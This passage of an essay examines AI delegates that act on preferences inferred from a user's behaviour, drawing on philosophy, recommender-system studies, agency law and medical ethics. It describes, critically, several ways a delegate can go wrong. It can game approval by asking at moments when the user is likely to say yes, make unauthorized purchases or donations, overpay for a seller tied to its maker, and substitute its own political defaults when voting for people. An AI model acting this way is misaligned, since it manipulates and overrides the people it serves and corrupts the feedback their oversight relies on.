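Frankfurt describes three drug addicts. The unwilling addict can't stop taking the drug and wishes he weren't moved by his desire for it. The willing addict can't stop either, but he is delighted with his condition. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has never considered whether he wants to be moved by that desire and doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. All three could buy the same drug on the same days, so their purchases would not show who endorsed the habit.

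Jonas is a mild case of the unwilling addict, but people are probably more like the wanton when it comes to most everyday purchases. Ruth may never have considered whether she approves of preferring oat milk. If so, a delegate that asks her is inviting her to form a view rather than learning one she already had.

Frankfurt pointed out that a person can want to do something without being aware of it, as Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* notes. An inferred preference can therefore be accurate and still surprise the principal, who can't endorse it until someone points it out.

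### What approval can depend on

The main objection to Frankfurt is that a person's approval may be no more their own than the desire they approve of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) gives the extreme case of someone brainwashed into endorsing a motive. It also lists depression, anxiety and fatigue among the things that can deprive people of control over themselves. On a gloomy Sunday, Jonas might condemn all the television he has enjoyed. Because he expects his partner to agree, he might say in front of her that he wants to watch less. People also adapt to what is available, so if his friends have moved away, Jonas may have come to approve of evenings alone with his phone because he no longer expects anything else.

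Some philosophers therefore add conditions about how the endorsement came about. These conditions are hard to state without assuming what they are supposed to explain. Everyone's views have causes, so the conditions must specify which causes undermine self-government, and that requires some idea of what self-government is.

The other well-known objection is that stopping at the second order seems arbitrary. If Jonas's desire to watch less has authority over his desire to watch, perhaps a third-order desire has authority over that one. Bernheim and Rangel's problem with meta-choices has the same structure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt first appealed to a person's "decisive commitments" and later to "satisfaction", meaning the person feels no restlessness or resistance about what moves them. Satisfaction is easier to look for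 than an endless series of approvals, but someone who has adapted to a bad situation may feel it too.

A person's reflective view should not always override their immediate preference. Someone raised to feel guilty about all leisure might be freer if they ignored their second thoughts and watched a film.

Endorsement is still worth checking, because Jonas is the person entitled to decide how to spend his evenings and his money. But the objections mean that a single "yes" is weak evidence. A builder can't rule out every distorting influence but can avoid the obvious ones, for example by not having the delegate ask late at night.

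### An impulsive and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how conflicts like Jonas's can mislead even a company that only wants to make its users happy. It compares the company to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and watches videos one after another. The average video is worth *v* to the reflective self, which could get *W* from spending the same time on something else. After each video, the reflective self wants to continue with probability *s* (*q* in their notation). Once it has had enough, further videos are worth nothing to it.

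The impulsive self simply reacts to the video on the screen. The video appeals to it with probability *p*, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness", and when it does, the user goes straight on to the next one. The reflective self can decide whether to leave only when the video doesn't appeal to the impulsive self.

A session therefore has two phases. During the first, the reflective self wants to be there. This lasts for 1/(1 − *s*) videos on average, and each brings a net benefit of *v* − *W*. During the second, the impulsive self keeps the user watching for another *p*/(1 − *p*) videos on average, and each costs *W* in lost time. The expected length of a session, *T*, and its expected net benefit to the reflective self, *U*, are:

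*T* = 1/(1 − *s*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

*U* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *s*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. It anticipates the second phase and stays away if *U* would be negative.

Suppose a video is worth 3 to Jonas's reflective self and his time is worth 1. The table shows what happens as the company changes its selection of videos.

| Selection of videos | *s* | *p* | Average videos per session | Net benefit to the reflective self |
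|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds his interest for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 6 |
| Even more moreish | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

If the company sees only that sessions have grown from five videos to nine, it can't tell whether Jonas's benefit is 18 or 6. If it keeps making the videos more moreish, sessions grow to almost 15 videos while his benefit shrinks to almost nothing. Then he suddenly stops using the app. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some of the heaviest users of a platform announce they are deleting their accounts.

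Moreishness isn't always bad, because moreish videos can be more enjoyable. If each video were worth 3 + *p* instead of 3, raising *p* from 0 to 0.5 would increase Jonas's benefit from 10 to 11.5, but raising it to 0.9 would reduce it to 5.5. Engagement can also mislead when the user has no impulsive self. For example, someone may watch a long series of instructional videos when a short one would have taught them the same thing.

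Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones, which critics of the idea of an inner rational agent would dispute. But the main lesson doesn't depend on that assumption. Anyone who thinks Jonas's reflective view matters has to accept that his viewing time doesn't reveal it.

### Signals that tell the cases apart

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several sources of evidence besides session length. A company could ask people after a session how happy they were with it. If satisfaction at first rises with session length and then falls, the videos are probably both valuable and moreish. The company could also ask how long people had meant to stay. In the third row of the table, Jonas wanted to watch five videos on average and watched nine, so he regrets four. Zero regret would be a poor goal, however, because someone who never opens the app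 has nothing to regret.

Another signal is whether people come back. If those who use an app stay longer but fewer people open it each day, the app may be becoming more tempting but less useful. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes a live test on a Chinese video platform that found the opposite pattern, with retention improving while viewing time fell. Based on the model, we would expect this result if the new recommendations wasted less of people's time.

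Interruptions are especially informative. A break has little effect on someone who still wants to watch, but if they don't, it gives their reflective self a chance to leave. Autoplay has the opposite effect, so if it increases the viewing of celebrity gossip much more than the viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. These inferences depend on a prior judgment about how breaks and autoplay affect people, and Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that behavioral data alone can't supply it.

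Jonas's delegate may have evidence of this kind. If he usually closes the app during an advertisement, the advertisements may be working as breaks, and paying to remove them could leave him worse off by his own standards. But he may close the app just because they annoy him, so the delegate should ask him about the pattern before drawing a conclusion.

### Engagement compared with what people say they want

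Field studies have found a gap between engagement and stated preferences, though its size depends on the content. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 users of Twitter (now X) for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked each user, for every tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

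Overall, users rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much ratings typically vary). But they rated the political tweets in the engagement ranking 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological one. The engagement-ranked tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site.

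Engagement was therefore an acceptable guide to what these users wanted overall, but a poor one for politics. A delegate that checked only the average accuracy of its inferences would miss a problem concentrated in one area of the principal's life.

Later research has looked at broader values. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied X's "For You" feed. According to Stanford (2026), they found a fundamental misalignment between the feed's content and users' stated personal values. The algorithm gives particular weight to replies, and people often reply to things they dislike. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), researchers re-ranked posts from people's feeds by values those people had rated highly in a questionnaire. These feeds differed substantially from the engagement-ranked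 ones.

The largest experiment shows that time spent on a platform reveals little about people's experience. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to test feed rankings with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. They randomly assigned people to the platforms' usual rankings or to one of five alternatives, most of which aimed to reduce political hostility. Under the alternatives, people spent 0.32 minutes more per day on X, 0.37 less on Facebook and 0.20 less on Reddit. They also reported slightly fewer positive experiences, but those reports cover all the platforms together, so they don't establish that the people who spent longer on X enjoyed it less.

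Engagement and satisfaction can also rise together. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a seven-day test on a short-video platform in which researchers trained the ranking partly on users' answers to satisfaction questionnaires. Watch time and reported satisfaction both increased. So a delegate can't assume that Jonas regrets whatever he does most, and has to check.

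### Four checks and how they fail

The easiest check is to state the inferred rule in plain words and ask whether the principal accepts it. The wording has to include the evidence and the consequence, as in "You watch short videos most nights. Should I pay $40 a year so that ads don't interrupt them?" Almost anyone would agree with a vaguer sentence, such as "You value relaxing in the evening", so their answer wouldn't show whether they want the purchase. Even a precise question can get a misleading answer, because people like to give answers that reflect well on them. Jonas may say he prefers documentaries because he wishes he did.

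If he accepts the rule, the delegate can test it again in another frame, such as by asking in the morning instead of at night, or by asking which subscriptions he would cancel instead of which he would keep. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) changed the frame more elaborately in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*. They interviewed 20 young adults who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with low-quality posts. To discourage flattering answers, they asked participants to build a feed for an imaginary person. Participants chose more reliable sources than an engagement-maximizing feed contained, and considered the result more satisfying.

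But people may use different standards when they choose for someone else. The participants considered the imaginary person's social relationships, and someone who would recommend careful reporting to a stranger may still want jokes at the end of a long day. When two frames produce conflicting answers, the delegate has no neutral frame for deciding between them, so it should treat the preference as unendorsed for now. Agreement between frames is also weaker evidence of endorsement if the same influence affects both, for example because one company designed both screens.

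Asking again later can help rule out some influences that rewording the question can't. If Jonas gives the same answer two weeks later, a passing mood is unlikely to explain it. But waiting doesn't help with adaptation, which tends to grow stronger with time, and some decisions can't wait two weeks. A different answer also doesn't prove that the first was mistaken, since people can abandon their earlier plans and still be governing themselves.

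Finally, the principal can review a sample of what the delegate has done. Jonas might look at ten purchases every few months and mark any he wishes the delegate hadn't made. Concrete cases can reveal exceptions he didn't think of when he approved the rule. The delegate must pick the sample at random, because otherwise it could show him only the purchases he is likely to approve.

Hindsight distorts this check. Jonas knows how each purchase turned out, and may approve a reckless one that happened to go well. He also already has the things he is judging, and the mug experiments found that people value things more once they own them. Whether his later approval makes an unauthorized purchase binding is a separate, legal question. Small samples are also less informative than they look. If Jonas would object to one purchase in seven, a random sample of 20 would include no objectionable purchases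 almost 5% of the time.

The checks are more useful together because they fail for different reasons. Waiting can show that a mood affected the first answer, and a review can show that a rule didn't work as well as it sounded. But a preference that the delegate itself produced could still pass every check.

### When the delegate changes the preference

Suppose the delegate buys the ad-free version without asking. A year later Jonas watches for three hours a night and says, morning and evening, that he loves it. His behavior now supports the inference much better than it did when the delegate made it.

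An experiment on X suggests that such changes can outlast their cause. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active US users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed engaged more, and their political opinions became more conservative. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), which puts the number of participants at nearly 5,000.

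Part of the explanation may be that a feed influences later choices that seem independent of it. Milli and colleagues point out that people tend to follow accounts they have seen in their timelines, so an engagement-based ranking eventually changes the chronological feed too. Political opinions are different from subscription habits, but a builder still can't assume that turning a delegate off for a week will reveal what the principal wanted before they started using it.

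Kleinberg and colleagues don't capture this problem in their model because they treat users as unchanging. They say future models should include habit formation.

Changing a preference isn't always wrong. If Omar's delegate orders fennel because the usual vegetables have run out, and he discovers that he likes it, he has gained something. The test is whether he would still approve if he knew how the preference came about. A delegate can help by keeping a record from before it began to act and showing it to the user. Jonas's delegate might write, "Before I removed the ads, you watched for two hours a night and told me you wanted to cut down. You now watch for three. Do you want to renew?" Jonas's preferences may already have changed by the time he answers, but he can at least compare them with what he did and wanted before.

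### Why a delegate should not maximize approval

The AI researcher Abram Demski explains in *Legitimate Deliberation* why training a delegate to get as much endorsement as possible would go wrong. The delegate could learn to predict what people will endorse and then search for whatever they would endorse most. Demski expects that the option it found would probably exploit some flaw in how people give their endorsement.

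In Jonas's case, such a search might find that he says yes more often after eleven at night, when the request interrupts a video, and when he has already refused twice. It might also find that he approves almost anything described as a discount. A delegate scored on approvals would drift toward asking late at night, at bad moments and in flattering terms, even if nobody had designed it to manipulate him, and its records would make him look very satisfied.

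Demski observes that people discount what they think when they are dreaming, exhausted or drunk. Courts may likewise refuse to enforce a contract that someone signed while drunk. He uses "legitimacy" for the ideal that endorsement is meant to track, and argues that feedback obtained by manipulating people isn't legitimate. He suggests that a system should at least "quantilize" endorsement, which roughly means picking at random from the options that score well instead of searching for the highest-scoring one, which is the most likely to exploit a flaw in the scoring.

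For a commercial delegate, a simpler precaution is to decide how to ask Jonas without using a prediction of his answer. The builder can set the time of day and the wording in advance and use them for every request, including those the company would prefer him to refuse. The delegate can then treat his approval as permission to go ahead, and it has nothing to gain from extracting that approval.

### A rule for asking

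Even a careful delegate can't run every check before every purchase, so it needs a way to decide which inferences are worth a question. Let *q* be the probability that the principal endorses the preference behind an act, *L* the loss if they don't, and *c* the cost to them of being asked. If the delegate acts without asking, there is a probability of 1 − *q* that it causes the loss, so the expected loss is (1 − *q*) × *L*. If it asks, and the principal answers accurately, it avoids that loss but imposes the cost *c*. It should therefore act unasked only if

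(1 − *q*) × *L* < *c*,

which is the same as *q* > 1 − *c*/*L*.

The ad-free version costs $40 and can't be refunded, so *L* is at least $40. Suppose Jonas would pay $1 to avoid a question. Then *q* must exceed 1 − 1/40, or 97.5%. If the delegate is 95% sure that he endorses the preference, acting without asking has an expected loss of $2, so it should ask. At 98%, the expected loss is 80 cents and the question isn't worth his time.

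If Jonas would notice the purchase and could cancel it for a refund with $2 worth of effort, the threshold falls to 50%. Repetition raises the threshold. Ruth's biscuits might cost $3 a week, so a delegate that considered each packet separately would need to be only 67% sure. But if she would take 20 weeks to notice and stop an unwanted order, the loss is $60 and the delegate needs to be more than 98.3% sure. The builder should calculate *L* as the total loss from a wrong inference until the principal is likely to correct it. Otherwise, the delegate will never ask about small, regular purchases.

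The variable *c* includes only the principal's time and attention. The company may lose a sale if Jonas says no, but that is not a reason to avoid asking him. The rule also compares only two courses of action. If Jonas can't answer and the stakes are high, the delegate has a third option, which is not to make the purchase.

### Why accuracy cannot stand in for endorsement

Most builders will have a good estimate of how well their delegate predicts choices but a poor estimate of *q*, so they may use predictive accuracy in place of *q*. The 74% match rate in the lottery experiment is far below 97.5%, but even a perfect match rate would not be enough.

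Suppose the delegate is 99% sure that Jonas would tap "buy" if he saw the offer tonight, and that people in his position endorse such a purchase half the time. Then *q* is about 50%, and acting unasked has an expected loss of $20. A delegate that used 99% for *q* would put the expected loss at 40 cents and buy without asking. Better predictions could make this error worse, because a delegate that learned to anticipate Jonas's late-night impulses would become more confident about the purchases he is most likely to regret.

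To estimate *q*, a delegate needs answers about endorsement, from the checks or from other people in similar situations. The 97.5% threshold is demanding. With no other evidence, a delegate would need Jonas to approve about 119 randomly chosen acts of the same kind, without a single objection, to be 95% confident that he endorses more than 97.5% of them. Few delegates will have that much evidence about one person's subscriptions. A delegate should therefore nearly always ask before a costly act that the principal can't undo, unless the principal has given a clear instruction.

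### What too many questions do to the answers

The rule assumes that people answer accurately when asked, but this becomes less likely as the number of questions grows. Milli and colleagues asked each person about roughly 20 tweets, and although they excluded anyone who failed their attention checks, they could not rule out that fatigue had affected the results. Stray and colleagues received 16,823 responses to their first survey, 5,700 to their second and 3,739 to their third. The surveys don't account for the whole decline, since many of those people had stopped using the extension, but a delegate that depends on frequent answers has to expect that some questions will go unanswered.

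A principal may keep answering questions without reading them carefully. Let *r* be the share of unendorsed acts that the principal would catch when asked. The benefit of asking is *r* × (1 − *q*) × *L*. If the delegate is 95% sure about the $40 purchase, a question is worth $2 when Jonas reads it carefully. If he is tapping "yes" on most requests and would catch only 40% of the bad ones, the question is worth 80 cents, less than the dollar it costs him. The purchase is as risky as before, but asking about it no longer protects him much.

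Careless approvals also distort the delegate's estimates. If it counts each tap as an endorsement, *q* rises, and it starts to act without asking on preferences that Jonas never considered. A builder can detect this by recording how quickly Jonas answers, and should give little weight to a run of half-second approvals.

The delegate should ask fewer, broader questions. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia consider it infeasible to ask people about every item they see, and look for ways to learn their wider values instead. Asking Jonas once whether he wants to remove advertisements from apps he is trying to use less could settle a dozen purchase decisions. Misunderstanding his answer would also do more harm because it would affect all of them, so the delegate should ask when Jonas has time to think and show him the purchases his answer would affect.

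## Obtaining authority to act on an inference

Leila has an AI delegate that pays her electricity, water and phone bills. Every December for six years, she has given $200 to a local food bank, and when the app asked what mattered to her, she wrote that she was proud of these gifts. This year she is busy and still hasn't sent the money by December 30, so the delegate sends it for her. She would have done it herself the next day, and she endorses the preference behind the gift. But she asked the delegate to pay her bills, and that request didn't cover donations.

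Leila would have said yes, but she had not given permission. The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, treats that permission as the foundation of the relationship.

### What an agent may conclude from conduct

US courts often rely on the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of agency law written by judges, lawyers and scholars. Under the Restatement, an agent has actual authority if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wishes the agent to act. This belief must also accord with "the principal's manifestations to the agent", meaning what the principal has expressed in words or conduct.

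Having authority therefore depends partly on predicting what the principal wants, but the prediction must be based on something the principal expressed. Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025), a law school textbook, gives the example of a bike shop assistant who reads in a magazine that shop owners typically want their assistants to fetch coffee. The assistant buys a coffee and has the seller bill the owner. The assistant probably has no authority to do this, even if the owner happens to want coffee, because the belief came from the magazine and not from anything the owner expressed. A delegate that sends Leila's money to a food bank because similar customers usually give in December probably lacks authority for the same reason.

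Leila's own record is better evidence of what she wants, but she made those six gifts to help the food bank, not to tell her delegate anything. A principal can, however, communicate through conduct toward the agent. A company that hires someone as a sales representative has shown that it wants them to sell, even if nobody says so. An agent can also learn from how the principal reacted to earlier acts. DeMott's *Ratification* cites a comment in the Restatement, for which she was the Reporter, that it matters whether the principal knew of similar past actions and went along with them. If Leila had known that the delegate paid the food bank last year and had let the payment stand, the delegate would have some basis for paying again.

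A principal who gives an agent a task also gives it implied authority to do what is necessary or incidental to that task. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, compare this with how AI systems must work from incomplete goals. In their example, a principal asks an agent to send a document overnight, to arrive by 10 a.m., for no more than $100. The agent may reasonably choose a $95 courier over the $75 postal service if the postal service has been unreliable. But if the agent spends $150 and this exceeds its authority, it has to pay the extra $50.

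Past behavior can help an agent fill in details that an instruction leaves out. An agent should interpret instructions in context, including the circumstances it knows about. If Leila had written "send my usual Christmas gifts", the delegate could have used her six past payments to the food bank to work out that it should get $200. Without an instruction to give, those payments can't authorize the gift.

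A case in Open Casebook shows how strictly a court may apply this distinction. Frank Koricic had signed medical documents for his mother, Manda, for ten years, always with her permission. When she entered a nursing home in 2005, she understood that he would handle the admission papers. He signed them all, including an optional agreement to take any dispute to arbitration instead of court. After her death he sued the home for negligence, and the home argued that the agreement bound her estate. In 2009 the Nebraska Supreme Court held that Frank had authority to sign the papers required for admission but not the optional agreement.

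In 2014, a federal court in Pennsylvania reached the opposite result on a similar agreement. John Batz, who was blind, told a nurse that his wife should sign his admission documents for him, and he stayed in the room while she read and signed them. The court held that she had express authority. Neither court's decision depended on how well the relative could predict what the patient would have agreed to.

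The law gives agents much more room to infer that their authority has ended. According to the American Law Institute, actual authority ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer assent. If Leila's delegate learns that she has moved out of her apartment, it should stop renewing the internet service there and ask her, even though she never withdrew her instruction to renew it. She can also revoke the delegate's authority at any time by telling it, whatever she agreed to earlier.

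### Approval after the act

Leila may see the payment on her bank statement and be delighted. A principal can ratify an unauthorized act by agreeing afterward to be bound by it. The law then treats the act as if the agent had been authorized all along.

But the principal has to know what they are approving. The Ninth Circuit's *Ratification*, a jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge of the relevant events. DeMott adds that the approval must be specific. She describes a man whose lawyer settled his injury claim for $25,000 without permission and stole the money. The man recovered $25,000 from a fund that compensates clients of dishonest lawyers. The insurer then argued that he had ratified the settlement by keeping the fund's payment, but a Colorado court held that his actions did not clearly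 amount to ratification, since nothing he signed indicated that they would.

Suppose Leila's delegate had also ticked a box that made her gift monthly. If she approved the December payment without knowing about the box, she would not have ratified the later payments. If she never looked at her statement, she would not have ratified any of the payments.

Silence is harder to interpret when the principal knows what the delegate has done. DeMott explains that silence alone doesn't show consent, but that courts may infer it from the parties' past dealings or from the principal's keeping a benefit. A company could easily abuse this by having its delegate buy things before asking and treating any purchase the customer doesn't cancel as approved. Customers who rarely check their accounts would then seem to approve the most purchases.

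DeMott also compares the right to ratify to a financial option. If an agent agrees to buy something without authority, the principal can wait to see whether its price rises before deciding whether to accept the deal. Meanwhile, the seller may be passing up other buyers. Ratification can therefore be unfair to the other party even when it suits the principal. A delegate that regularly acted without authority and relied on later approval would impose this uncertainty on everyone it dealt with.

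### How the law treats software

These rules were made for human agents, and US law generally treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it. Riedl and Desai point out that, unlike a human agent, software does not agree to act under the principal's control and cannot be penalized for misconduct.

A federal appeals court took a similar view of an AI shopping agent in August 2026. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose browser assistant logs in to customers' Amazon accounts and shops at their direction. In March, a lower court had barred the assistant from Amazon's site, reasoning that Amazon hadn't authorized the access, even if its customers had. The appeals court reversed that order, calling the agent "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes", according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026). It held that the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers.

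The ruling concerns only anti-hacking laws and came at a preliminary stage, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains. The court relied on the fact that the assistant's instructions passed through the customer's own computer, and it left open whether a more autonomous agent would be treated differently. The court didn't have to decide when a customer has authorized a purchase.

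The Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025) is a template from the United Nations commission on trade law for national legislation on the use of automated systems in contracts. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. That person can't avoid attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected. However, unless the parties agree otherwise, Article 8 prevents the other party from relying on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

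Suppose Leila's delegate renews her phone contract and mistakenly orders 30 extra lines. The phone company should probably realize that a household customer didn't expect this, so under Article 8 it couldn't hold her to the order. If the delegate adds only one extra line, the company has no reason to be suspicious, and she may have to pay.

Treating software as a tool is simpler for shops, but it can leave the principal with less protection than a human agent would provide. The agent who overspent on the courier owed the principal $50. Software has no money of its own, so Leila would have to seek compensation from the company that made it, and her success might depend on the terms she accepted. She might also have to pay for the extra line even if she never gave permission for it, so a builder can't infer that the delegate had permission to make a purchase just because the purchase is legally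 binding.

Riedl and Desai identify another gap concerning loyalty. An AI delegate might find an item for $425 but buy it for $450 because the delegate's maker has a deal with the seller. A human agent who did this would breach a legal duty. Under the American Law Institute's rules, a principal can consent to such conduct, but only after the agent has disclosed the important facts, and only for a specific act or type of act. A general sentence in the terms of service would be unlikely to meet that standard.

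### Predicting the wishes of patients

Medicine has the longest experience of acting on predicted wishes, because doctors often have to treat people who are too ill to say what they want. The usual standard is substituted judgment, in which someone, typically a close relative, tries to make the decision the patient would have made.

Relatives are not very good at predicting what treatment a patient would want. In 2006 David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations, and the people who would decide for them tried to predict their answers. The predictions were right 68% of the time, and were no more accurate when the patient had chosen the person who would decide or had discussed treatment preferences with them.

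In 2014 Annette Rid and Wendler proposed a statistical alternative, the patient preference predictor. It would use the preferences of people with similar characteristics, such as age and sex, to estimate what a patient wants. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalized version, a language model trained on material by or about the patient, such as emails, social media posts and medical records.

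Critics object that even a perfect prediction would not exercise the patient's autonomy. Someone who refuses a ventilator has reasons, perhaps religious ones or a memory of how her father died. A program that predicts her refusal from her age and sex uses none of those reasons, and she might be offended to learn that the decision was made that way.

Defenders can reply that an unconscious patient can't exercise her autonomy, and that a relative who guesses her wishes doesn't exercise it for her either. If someone has to guess, guessing correctly seems more respectful. The personalized predictor also addresses part of the objection, since it draws on what the patient herself wrote. Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler reviewed the autonomy-based criticisms in 2022 and concluded that they are not a reason to reject a predictor.

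These replies are persuasive for patients who can't be asked, but they don't apply to Leila's delegate, which could have sent her a message. Her gift also illustrates the critics' concern, because part of the point of giving to the food bank may be that she decides to do it. It's doubtful that a payment her software made without her knowledge is a gift from her.

If a patient has appointed her daughter to decide for her, the daughter keeps that role even if an old friend or a computer would predict the patient's wishes more accurately. The low accuracy figures therefore don't mean that hospitals should let the best predictor decide, though a predictor can advise the daughter. A patient who prefers to rely on the predictor could say so while she is well, and the doctors would then be following her decision to use it.

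### Five conditions for legitimate delegation

*Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mateescu, 2026) proposes five conditions that a person's relationship with an AI agent should meet, beyond the usual requirements that the software be reliable and secure. They are authorization, bounded scope, intelligible oversight, contestability and the preservation of practical human capacities. The table applies them to Leila's instruction to pay her bills and to the delegate's inference that it should also make gifts on her behalf.

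| Condition | Paying bills, as she instructed | Making gifts, as it inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization: she decides what to delegate and can withdraw it | She chose the task | She made no such choice |
| Bounded scope: the delegate's powers have clear limits | Three companies, up to $600 a month | Whatever limits the delegate infers |
| Intelligible oversight: she can find out what it did, why, and under what authority | A log links each payment to her instruction | A log links each payment to a pattern in her behavior |
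| Contestability: she can interrupt, change or reverse what it does | She can pause a payment or dispute a bill | She can object once she notices |
| Preserved capacities: she stays able to supervise and judge | She checks the bills every few months | She no longer thinks about whom to support |

A well-designed delegate could improve several entries in the last column. It could notify Leila at once, explain the pattern it found and delay the payment for a week so she could cancel it. But she still wouldn't have authorized the payment. Mateescu holds that passively using a system or accepting a platform's general conditions can't legitimately create a delegation, because acting for someone requires a transfer of discretion based on that person's intentions.

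Leila does intend the food bank to get $200, so the inference is accurate, but she may not intend her software to send the money. She might want to wait for her bonus, give in her late mother's name or bring a check to the food bank's Christmas party. Six years of gifts are good evidence that she intends to give, but almost no evidence that she intends the software to do it for her.

Inferring limits is also a problem. A $600 ceiling that Leila sets herself protects her if the delegate misunderstands her, but a limit the delegate infers relies on the same understanding that may be mistaken. If the delegate wrongly concludes that she wants to support every charity that writes to her, it will probably also conclude that she would accept a larger total.

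*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument for limiting an agent's authority. It proves that, under certain assumptions, letting an agent make all decisions is rational only if the principal would agree with the agent's preferences between actions after learning the agent's beliefs and values. But a principal can benefit from delegating a restricted set of decisions despite considerable disagreement.

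Their example is a bet on rain, which we can describe as a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. Leila thinks the chance of rain is 50%, so she would pay up to 50 cents for the ticket. Her agent will estimate the chance at either 60% or 40%, and she considers both equally likely. She also thinks the agent's estimates are far too cautious, so that 60% means it will certainly rain and 40% means it certainly won't. If the ticket costs 55 cents, she would not buy it herself, and the agent would buy it only if its estimate were 60%. She expects this to happen half the time and to earn her 45 cents when it does, for an average gain of 22.5 cents. Whatever the ticket costs, she expects to do at least as well by letting the agent decide.

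Leila and the agent still disagree about some tickets. If one costs 90 cents and the agent's estimate is 60%, she would want to buy it once she knew the estimate, but the agent would refuse. The refusal does no harm here, because without the agent she wouldn't have bought a 90-cent ticket either. It could matter a great deal if she let the agent make all her decisions. The result shows why a delegate that is good at paying bills may be a poor choice for managing Leila's whole life, though it doesn't show who should set the limits.

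Mateescu's fifth condition is the hardest to defend as a general requirement. People often delegate a task because they would be happy to forget how to do it, and Leila may never want to compare phone tariffs again. Mateescu cites a survey of 666 people in which those who used AI tools more often did worse on measures of critical thinking, but acknowledges that the survey didn't study delegation. The association also doesn't show that the tools were the cause. The condition is more convincing if it covers only the skills Leila needs to supervise the delegate, because a log won't help her much if she can no longer tell whether a bill is too high.

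### Mirroring wishes or serving interests

A mandate must also specify whether the delegate should do what Leila would do or what would be best for her. Political theorists have long debated the same question about elected representatives. They call a representative who votes as the constituents would a "delegate", and one who votes according to their own view of what is best a "trustee". This sense of "delegate" is narrower than the one in "AI delegate", which could play either role. Edmund Burke defended trustees in 1774, telling the voters of Bristol that "your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment".

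In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared the two roles in simulated votes on US policies. They had GPT-4o invent biographies of 100 Americans and used four models from OpenAI and Anthropic to vote on their behalf. Some policies concerned contested issues, such as immigration and the minimum wage. Others concerned five topics on which experts largely agree, including vaccination and carbon emissions.

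In the delegate role, a model predicted how the person would vote. In the trustee role, it estimated how good a "yes" and a "no" would be for the person, on a scale from 0 to 100. In one version it did this for each of the next six five-year periods and then calculated a total for each vote:

*U* = *u*₀ + *αu*₁ + *α*²*u*₂ + *α*³*u*₃ + *α*⁴*u*₄ + *α*⁵*u*₅

Here *u*₀ is the estimate for the first five years, *u*₁ for the next five, and so on. The number *α*, between 0 and 1, determines how much the future counts. The model casts the vote with the higher total.

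Suppose a model scores a carbon tax for one voter over six successive periods as 30, 50, 60, 60, 60 and 60, because the tax costs her money at first and benefits her later. It scores no tax as 60, 50, 45, 45, 45 and 45. If all periods count equally (*α* = 1), the tax wins by 320 to 290. If each period counts half as much as the one before (*α* = 0.5), the tax loses by about 83 to 106. Whoever sets *α* can therefore decide her vote, even if everyone accepts the estimates.

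On the topics with an expert consensus, trustees that emphasized the long term usually agreed with the experts more often. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. On contested policies, the same trustees moved toward the model's default position, which is the answer it gave when asked about a policy without any voter in mind. These positions tended to be liberal. With GPT-4o, agreement with the default rose from 63% of votes in the delegate role to 83% in the trustee role, and with Claude Sonnet it rose from 57% to 72%. The effect varied greatly between groups of voters:

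| Simulated voters | Agreement with the model's default, delegate role | Agreement with the model's default, trustee role |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

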